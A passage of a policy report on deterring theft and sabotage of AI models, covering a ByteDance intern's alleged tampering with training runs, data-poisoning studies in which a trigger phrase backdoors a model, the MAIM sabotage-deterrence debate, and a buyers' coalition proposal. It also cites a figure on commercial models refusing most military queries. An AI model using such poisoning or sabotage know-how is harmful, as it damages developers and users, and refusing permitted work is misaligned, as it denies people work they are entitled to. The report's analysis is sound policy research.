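Without that link, withdrawing the award would punish Tian for conduct unrelated to the paper. Retracting the paper would be even harder to justify, since a retraction normally warns readers not to rely on the findings, and even the critics think the findings are sound. Either step would also affect his co-authors and ByteDance, the alleged victim. NeurIPS could have left the paper alone and withheld the prize from Tian personally after a separate inquiry.

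The award did have commercial value. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the venture capital firms 5Y Capital and IDG Capital confirmed investing in Tian's new company. They put in about $30 million at a $200 million valuation. The company has about ten staff and no product, and is building on the research that won the prize. Tian told the podcast that the publicity had helped his business.

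The dismissal, the lawsuit and the report to industry bodies therefore did not keep these investors away. The former colleagues have asked investors to check the original records before putting in more money. 虎嗅网 points out that until Tian releases a model, planned for 2027, investors depend heavily on his own account of its progress. It also says his reputation may put off some of the few top researchers he could hire. But refusals to work with him depend on individual judgement, and people will judge differently while the facts are disputed.

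### When sabotage looks like a fault

The people who worked on Goku say they spent months looking for the cause of their failures. When a few machines among hundreds misbehave, the cause may be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. They say they found the altered code by chance on 30 July 2024. According to login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used the machine, and the next day they found suspicious files in Tian's personal directory. Wang's colleagues noticed his deletions after 17 hours, because missing files are much easier to spot than a model that trains badly.

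Ordinary breakdowns are also common in large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or almost eight a day. Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Five deliberate stoppages in ten days would be hard to notice on that cluster. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 100-chip project would expect about one every three weeks, so five in ten days should make its engineers suspicious.

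Tampered data can be harder to notice because training may continue normally. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its prompt. The number of documents needed hardly changed as the models grew from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

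The models worked normally unless someone used the phrase, and the developer might be able to remove the fault easily, so this result does not show that 250 documents could delay a rival by six months. Alber and colleagues studied a subtler kind of harm in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. When they replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation, it became more likely to give harmful medical answers but still did as well as clean models on standard tests. A developer might release such a model and discover the problem only after customers complained.

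Stuxnet, the best-known case of industrial sabotage by computer, shows how long it can take to identify the saboteur. The program damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service in late 2009 and early 2010. A Belarusian security company discovered the program in June 2010, and by that November researchers had worked out what equipment it targeted. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built it. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

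A detailed public account of who was responsible came about two and a half years after the damage. If A took that long to identify B in the earlier example, both companies would probably have replaced their models several times. A six-month pause would hold back a product that had little to do with the sabotage. It might still deter B, as retesting athletes' samples may deter doping, but it would come too late to restore A's lead.

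If A has saved checkpoints, it can use them to find when training began to go wrong and restart from before the damage, which shortens the delay. Login records and code histories can provide evidence of whether A is telling the truth, which matters because a company whose training run failed through its own mistakes might prefer to accuse a rival.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage, which this report has so far treated as a wrong that a rule should discourage, could keep the peace between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

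The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts from the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They could do this because a leading AI project needs large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

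The response could begin with spying and hidden interference with training, and escalate to open attacks on power supplies or data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they recommend that states make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and give one another more insight into their projects.

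Critics have questioned whether states could observe a rival's progress well enough to sabotage it at the right time. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a government may not know how close its rival is or what sabotage would achieve. An important advance might come from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. A state that misjudged its rival's progress could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

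Sabotage may also delay the victim only briefly, since the victim can keep copies of its weights elsewhere and spread training across several sites. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, warned in 2025 that threats of preventive attack could make a crisis more dangerous. A government that expects an attack on its data centres has a reason to strike first or to hide its work.

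Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, and that AI companies' weak security makes them fairly easy to spy on. They also think states can clarify their red lines over time, and that racing without any deterrent would be riskier.

Great powers would probably consider sabotage if they felt sufficiently threatened, but it's less clear that the threat of sabotage would restrain anyone. A state whose training run fails because of hidden interference may blame its own hardware, and so learn nothing about its rival's willingness to attack. An open attack shows that willingness more clearly but invites retaliation. The state in second place also has the most to gain from slowing the leader, so it has a reason to call the leader's project dangerous whether or not it believes so.

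### Could a rule allow sabotage as deterrence?

A rule could forbid sabotage meant to overtake a rival and tolerate sabotage meant to prevent a catastrophe, but the same attack can serve both purposes. The 2015 pledge on cyber theft had the same weakness because it also depended on intent.

Existing international law offers little justification for deterrent sabotage. A state can take countermeasures only against a state that has broken an international obligation, and no general rule prohibits building very capable AI. A saboteur could plead necessity under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, but would have to show that sabotage was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. If states agreed by treaty to limit AI training, a breach could justify countermeasures, though not armed force. Sabotage would then be easier to defend if it enforced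 a limit that the saboteur also obeyed.

Without such a treaty, a rule could set conditions on what the saboteur does afterwards. Suppose State X disables State Y's training run and delays it by six months, and the rule requires X to stop its own comparable work for six months under inspection. X still gets the delay it wanted if it acted because it feared the project, but gains nothing if it hoped to overtake Y. Stuxnet would pass such a test fairly easily, since neither the United States nor Israel was trying to win a race with Iran to enrich uranium.

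This test has serious weaknesses. X would probably claim that its own project was the safe one and refuse to stop. If X had no comparable project, it would lose nothing by pausing. A third state could overtake both X and Y during the pause. Verifying the pause would raise the inspection problems described earlier, and X could avoid the test altogether by hiding its part in the sabotage. Y's companies could also still fairly ask who would pay for the damage.

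The rule can be much simpler for companies. A company can't justify sabotage as defending a nation's survival, and its government can investigate a dangerous project at a rival firm. The law can therefore prohibit commercial sabotage whatever motive the company gives. A company acting on its government's orders is a harder case, but the pause would have to cover its models too. Otherwise, the government could use the company to gain the lead that the rule denies the state.

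## What the cases share and what a rule would need

Whether the wrong is an invasion, a theft or an act of sabotage, someone has to decide what happened, how much evidence is enough and who must stop dealing with the wrongdoer. The main cases answered these questions in very different ways:

| Case | Forbidden act | Fact-finder | Standard of proof | Consequence | Third-party duty | Time to effect |
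| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manchuria, 1931 | Conquest | League of Nations | None formal; the conquest was public | Non-recognition | Do not recognise | No effect before Japan's defeat in 1945 |
| Baltic states, 1940 | Annexation | Each government | None formal; the annexation was public | Non-recognition, frozen assets | None binding; many governments refused recognition | 51 years |
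| Kuwait, 1990 | Annexation | UN Security Council | None formal; the invasion was public | Non-recognition, embargo, war | Do not recognise, even indirectly | Under seven months |
| Diamonds from the Republic of Congo, 2004 | Exporting stones of unexplained origin | Kimberley Process inspectors | The exporter had to explain its totals | Expulsion | Members trade only with one another | Same year |
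| Olympic relay, 2008 | Taking a banned drug | Laboratory and IOC | Positive test | Team lost its medals | None, but innocent team-mates lost medals too | Over eight years |
| US–China pledge, 2015 | State hacking for commercial gain | None | None | None specified | None | Intrusions were already falling |
| Fujian Jinhua, 2018 | Risk to US national security | Committee of US officials | Reasonable cause to believe | Loss of American equipment | Suppliers need a licence | Ten months after Micron sued |
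| SK batteries, 2021 | Using stolen trade secrets | US International Trade Commission | Default, after SK destroyed documents | Import ban, cancelled after a $1.8 billion settlement | Customers got time to switch | 22 months |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misusing customers' photos | FTC | Settlement, so no court tested it | Deletion of models | None | 90 days after the order |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Tampering with model training | Employer, then a court | Civil claim | Dismissal and 500,000 yuan | None | Dismissal within weeks; appeal pending in October 2026 |
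| Ding sanctions, 2026 | Benefiting from trade-secret theft | US government | Official determination | Sanctions on five entities | Americans may not make significant investments in them | Three and a half years after the copying |
| Distillation, 2026 | Unauthorised distillation | AI companies and US agencies | None set | Closed accounts | None | No public government penalty by early December |

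No AI developer appears in the table for evading a safety rule, because the European Commission has not publicly used its power to withdraw a model.

### What made denial work

The seriousness of the wrong does little to explain whether wrongdoers kept their gains. Japan kept Manchuria for over a decade after conquering it, while Jinhua's factory stalled over a dispute about memory chips. The strength of the evidence wasn't decisive either, since everyone knew what Japan had done and a judge later acquitted Jinhua.

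Denial worked best when the wrongdoer still needed something from the people who refused. Jinhua needed American machines, SK needed American car makers, and the Republic of Congo needed foreign buyers for its diamonds. Denial did less against Japan, which already had Manchuria and could hold it without anyone's approval, and against Everalbum, which lost its models but kept the engineers who could build new ones.

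Investigators also did better when they could require the accused to explain itself. The Republic of Congo's unexplained exports and SK's missing files counted against the accused.

The cases also differ in how long the stolen advantage lasted. A battery factory earns money for a long time, but an AI model may be out of date within a year, so a process that worked for batteries could be much too slow for AI.

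These are a few well-known cases, and other pressures affected several of them. For example, an army drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and criminal charges helped scare off Jinhua's partner. The cases are therefore better evidence of how denial fails than of how often it succeeds.

### When theft still pays

A simple calculation shows why speed matters so much. V is the value of the head start to the thief, p is the chance that someone proves the theft, d is the share of that value that others then deny the thief, F is the additional penalty, and C is the cost of stealing.

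If nobody proves the theft, the thief keeps V. If somebody does, the thief keeps V(1 − d). Weighting these outcomes by their chances gives an average of V(1 − pd). The thief always pays C and pays F only if caught, so theft pays when:

V(1 − pd) > C + pF

The following figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars, with V = 1,000, C = 50 and F = 100:

| Chance of proof (p) | Share denied (d) | Value left when proof arrives | Thief's net gain |
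| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | All | 700 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | All | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | All | 450 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | All | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | A quarter | About 658 |

Better proof and wider denial strengthen each other because the formula multiplies them. Better proof alone cuts the thief's gain by 200 and wider denial alone by 250, but together they cut it by 650, which still leaves the thief a small gain.

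The last row assumes that proof takes a year, by which time the thief has gained three-quarters of the value. Others can deny only 90% of the remaining quarter, so nearly all the benefit of good proof and wide denial disappears. The penalty would have to rise from 100 to about 831 to remove the thief's gain.

A year is a realistic delay, and it is longer than the average American lead over Chinese models since 2023, which Just Security puts at about seven months. The Trade Commission normally takes 16 or 17 months to decide a case.

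Distillation probably costs less than the 50 assumed here. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say the accused companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. IAPS calls the expected cost of breaking a provider's terms "trivial relative to the value of the extracted capabilities", and argues that detection without enforcement is therefore unlikely to change behaviour.

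The formula leaves out some things a real thief would care about, such as its reputation and the risk that its staff go to prison. It also requires a value for V, which is rarely known.

### The main objections

**Military use.** An army with stolen weights and enough chips can use the model to write code or analyse satellite images even if everyone refuses to trade with it. This limits d, the share of the model's value that outsiders can deny. If two-fifths of the value is military and outsiders can deny 90% of the rest, d is only 0.54. With p at 0.9 and no delay, the thief then nets 374 instead of 50.

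However, armies also buy from companies. IAPS cites an analysis of more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, which found that the military was seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models. Cutting off a supplier's chips and income could make its next model less useful to the army too, but it would not affect a copy that an intelligence service had stolen and was running itself.

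Once a thief publishes a model's weights, many of the people who benefit are innocent, and the time to act before publication can be very short. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of theft on 22 July. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that the company expected to release K3's full weights on 27 July, which would have left a government five days to act after the accusation. Semafor's technology editor argued in *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that "you can't stop software at the border" and that companies should strengthen their own defences.

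A rule can deny the developer government contracts, investment and hosting fees without penalizing the university or the hospital. This is fairer, but it would do little to a thief that published the weights to hurt a rival's sales and expected little revenue. Banning all use would be worse, because it would punish thousands of users for one company's conduct. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a badly drafted law could also cut American developers off from the global developer community while foreign companies kept distilling.

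The United States is open to a charge of hypocrisy, because American AI companies trained on other people's work, sometimes from pirated copies, and the US government spies on foreign countries. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, adds that defense officials have a reason to train around the refusals of commercial models. The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and research she cites found that commercial models refuse up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. She considers distilling a lawfully licensed model quite different from using false accounts, but wants Congress to write that distinction into law.

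Hypocrisy weakens denial even when the accusation is true. Denial depends on buyers in other countries, who have little reason to give up a cheap model at the request of an accuser that wouldn't accept the same rule. A more credible rule would cover developers in the countries that adopt it, which Huizenga's bill does not. The United States would also have to say whether American companies could use a Chinese model that U.S. intelligence agencies had stolen.

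**False findings and retaliation.** When copies are rare, almost a third of those accused can be innocent even if the test is fairly accurate. False findings also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding compared with theft. Suppose an honest developer's product is worth 1,000 and the regulator wrongly condemns one honest developer in ten. If d is 0.9 and F is 100, the developer loses 100 on average.

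Maldonado expects public listings under Huizenga's bill to rely largely on what AI companies disclose, without independent checks. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing even when the sources are secret. This would let an accused company answer the charge and foreign buyers judge whether to act on it.

Publishing evidence would not prevent retaliation. China's draft trade-secret rules would let it answer American sanctions with its own, which could harm companies that might have stolen nothing. A short restriction with a fixed end date would give the other side less to retaliate against than a permanent listing.

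**Refusal by powerful states.** The Security Council could act against Iraq because none of its five permanent members used its veto. The United States and China, both permanent members, have the leading AI companies, and either could veto action against its own developers. A rule that needs their agreement in each case would probably work only against weaker countries.

### What people have proposed for AI

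A limited search found no proposal, treaty draft or industry code under which states or companies would refuse to recognize a stolen AI capability. Several proposals contain parts of such a rule.

The proposal closest to benefit denial is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It would create an International AI Organization to certify countries whose AI regulation met agreed safety standards. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

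Countries usually hesitate to punish a violator because each hopes others will bear the cost. Trager and his co-authors suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that stopped enforcing them would risk losing access to the other members' markets.

Aviation already works partly this way. American regulators can ban airlines from countries that don't meet international safety standards, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their plan covers unsafe AI but not theft, and it leaves out military systems because they expect agreement on those to be slower and harder.

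The organisation would certify countries, not companies, so it would not need to investigate each model. But an honest developer in an uncertified country would lose its export market, and a thief in a certified country could keep selling.

Two treaty drafts aim to stop the development of superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a presumption against selling AI chips to countries outside the treaty. A 15-member council could find a violation by majority vote, call for sanctions and make a country give up hardware. As a last resort, members could sabotage a dangerous project.

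The draft's timetable is much faster than that of a trade case. An accused country would have five days to explain itself and would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of an order. But the draft's articles on training limits and disputes do not mention stolen models or specify who may use a model that a developer has already trained in breach.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the United States and China in charge of a similar system. This fits the balance of power better, but a finding against either country would presumably be very difficult. According to the proposal itself, governments do not yet have the political will for it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves the response to violations for future work.

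Other proposals extend existing promises. The Strategist's *Economic espionage in the AI age demands new responses*, an Australian commentary, calls on governments to apply the G20's statement on cyber theft to AI and back it with joint diplomatic and economic measures. Maldonado proposes that the United States and allies including Britain, Japan, Canada and France agree on norms against state-backed model theft. Both proposals aim to discourage theft, and neither covers what buyers should do with a model already stolen.

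*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect those models from theft. The accompanying code of practice expects measures such as encryption, access controls and simulated attacks. These measures make theft harder, but they don't require anyone to refuse a stolen model.

### A treaty, a coalition of buyers or an industry code

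A treaty could give inspectors a legal right to enter data centres and bind every member to the same third-party duty. It would be the best of the three designs for proving what happened, if the accused country had joined. But negotiations could take years, and a government that expected to gain from theft could stay out or insist on a national security exception.

An industry code could start soonest because it could build on the information that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share through the Frontier Model Forum. The Next Web compares this sharing to the way companies warn one another about cyberattacks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, wants more government oversight of it.

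The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists what members share: weaknesses in models, threats from particular attackers and information about dangerous capabilities. Members share this information only with each other, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. A stronger agreement could commit members not to host or invest in stolen models. But members would be judging their own competitors, and rivals who agree to shut out another company could break competition law. The agreement would also leave out the accused companies and most buyers.

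A coalition of buyers avoids some of these problems because its members don't need the accused country's consent. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think a few major players could begin such a system and others could join later. Governments could apply the rule to their own purchases first, then to those of the banks, hospitals and cloud companies they already regulate.

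Thieves would try to evade the coalition by changing names and addresses. A commentary from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes similar evasion in the spyware industry. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, but some sellers set up subsidiaries elsewhere. One of them, the Israeli company QuaDream, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers. The think tank recommends checking who owns every reseller and customer in the chain, and tracking key staff when they move to new companies.

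Trade law would also limit what the coalition could do. Trager and colleagues think import bans based on agreed safety standards would probably satisfy the World Trade Organization, provided they reduced the risk and no milder measure was reasonably available. A ban on stolen models would be harder to defend as a safety measure, because a stolen model can be safe. The coalition might have to rely on an exception for essential security interests, which fits military technology better than chatbots.

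The coalition of buyers looks like the most practical starting point. Its rule would need at least these features:

- A definition that covers copied weights, sabotage and breaches of specified safety rules, and applies to members' own companies. It could include distillation only where the distiller used false identities or got round access controls.
- An investigating panel that doesn't depend on the accuser, can examine secret records and publishes its reasons.
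- A first decision within about two months. If the evidence was strong, members would suspend new purchases while the developer produced its training records.
- A time limit based on the estimated head start, with an appeal and compensation for a developer that the panel had wrongly suspended.
- Time for innocent customers to switch, and no penalty for people who had downloaded the weights in good faith.

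Even a good rule might not deter theft by itself. Suppose the coalition can deny 60% of the value and prove 80% of thefts before any value is lost. With the other illustrative figures unchanged, the thief still nets 390. If better security raised the cost of stealing from 50 to 450, the thief would lose 10. Better security would also work against an army or a government that refused to join the coalition, since it doesn't depend on proof or on anyone's willingness to give up a cheap model.
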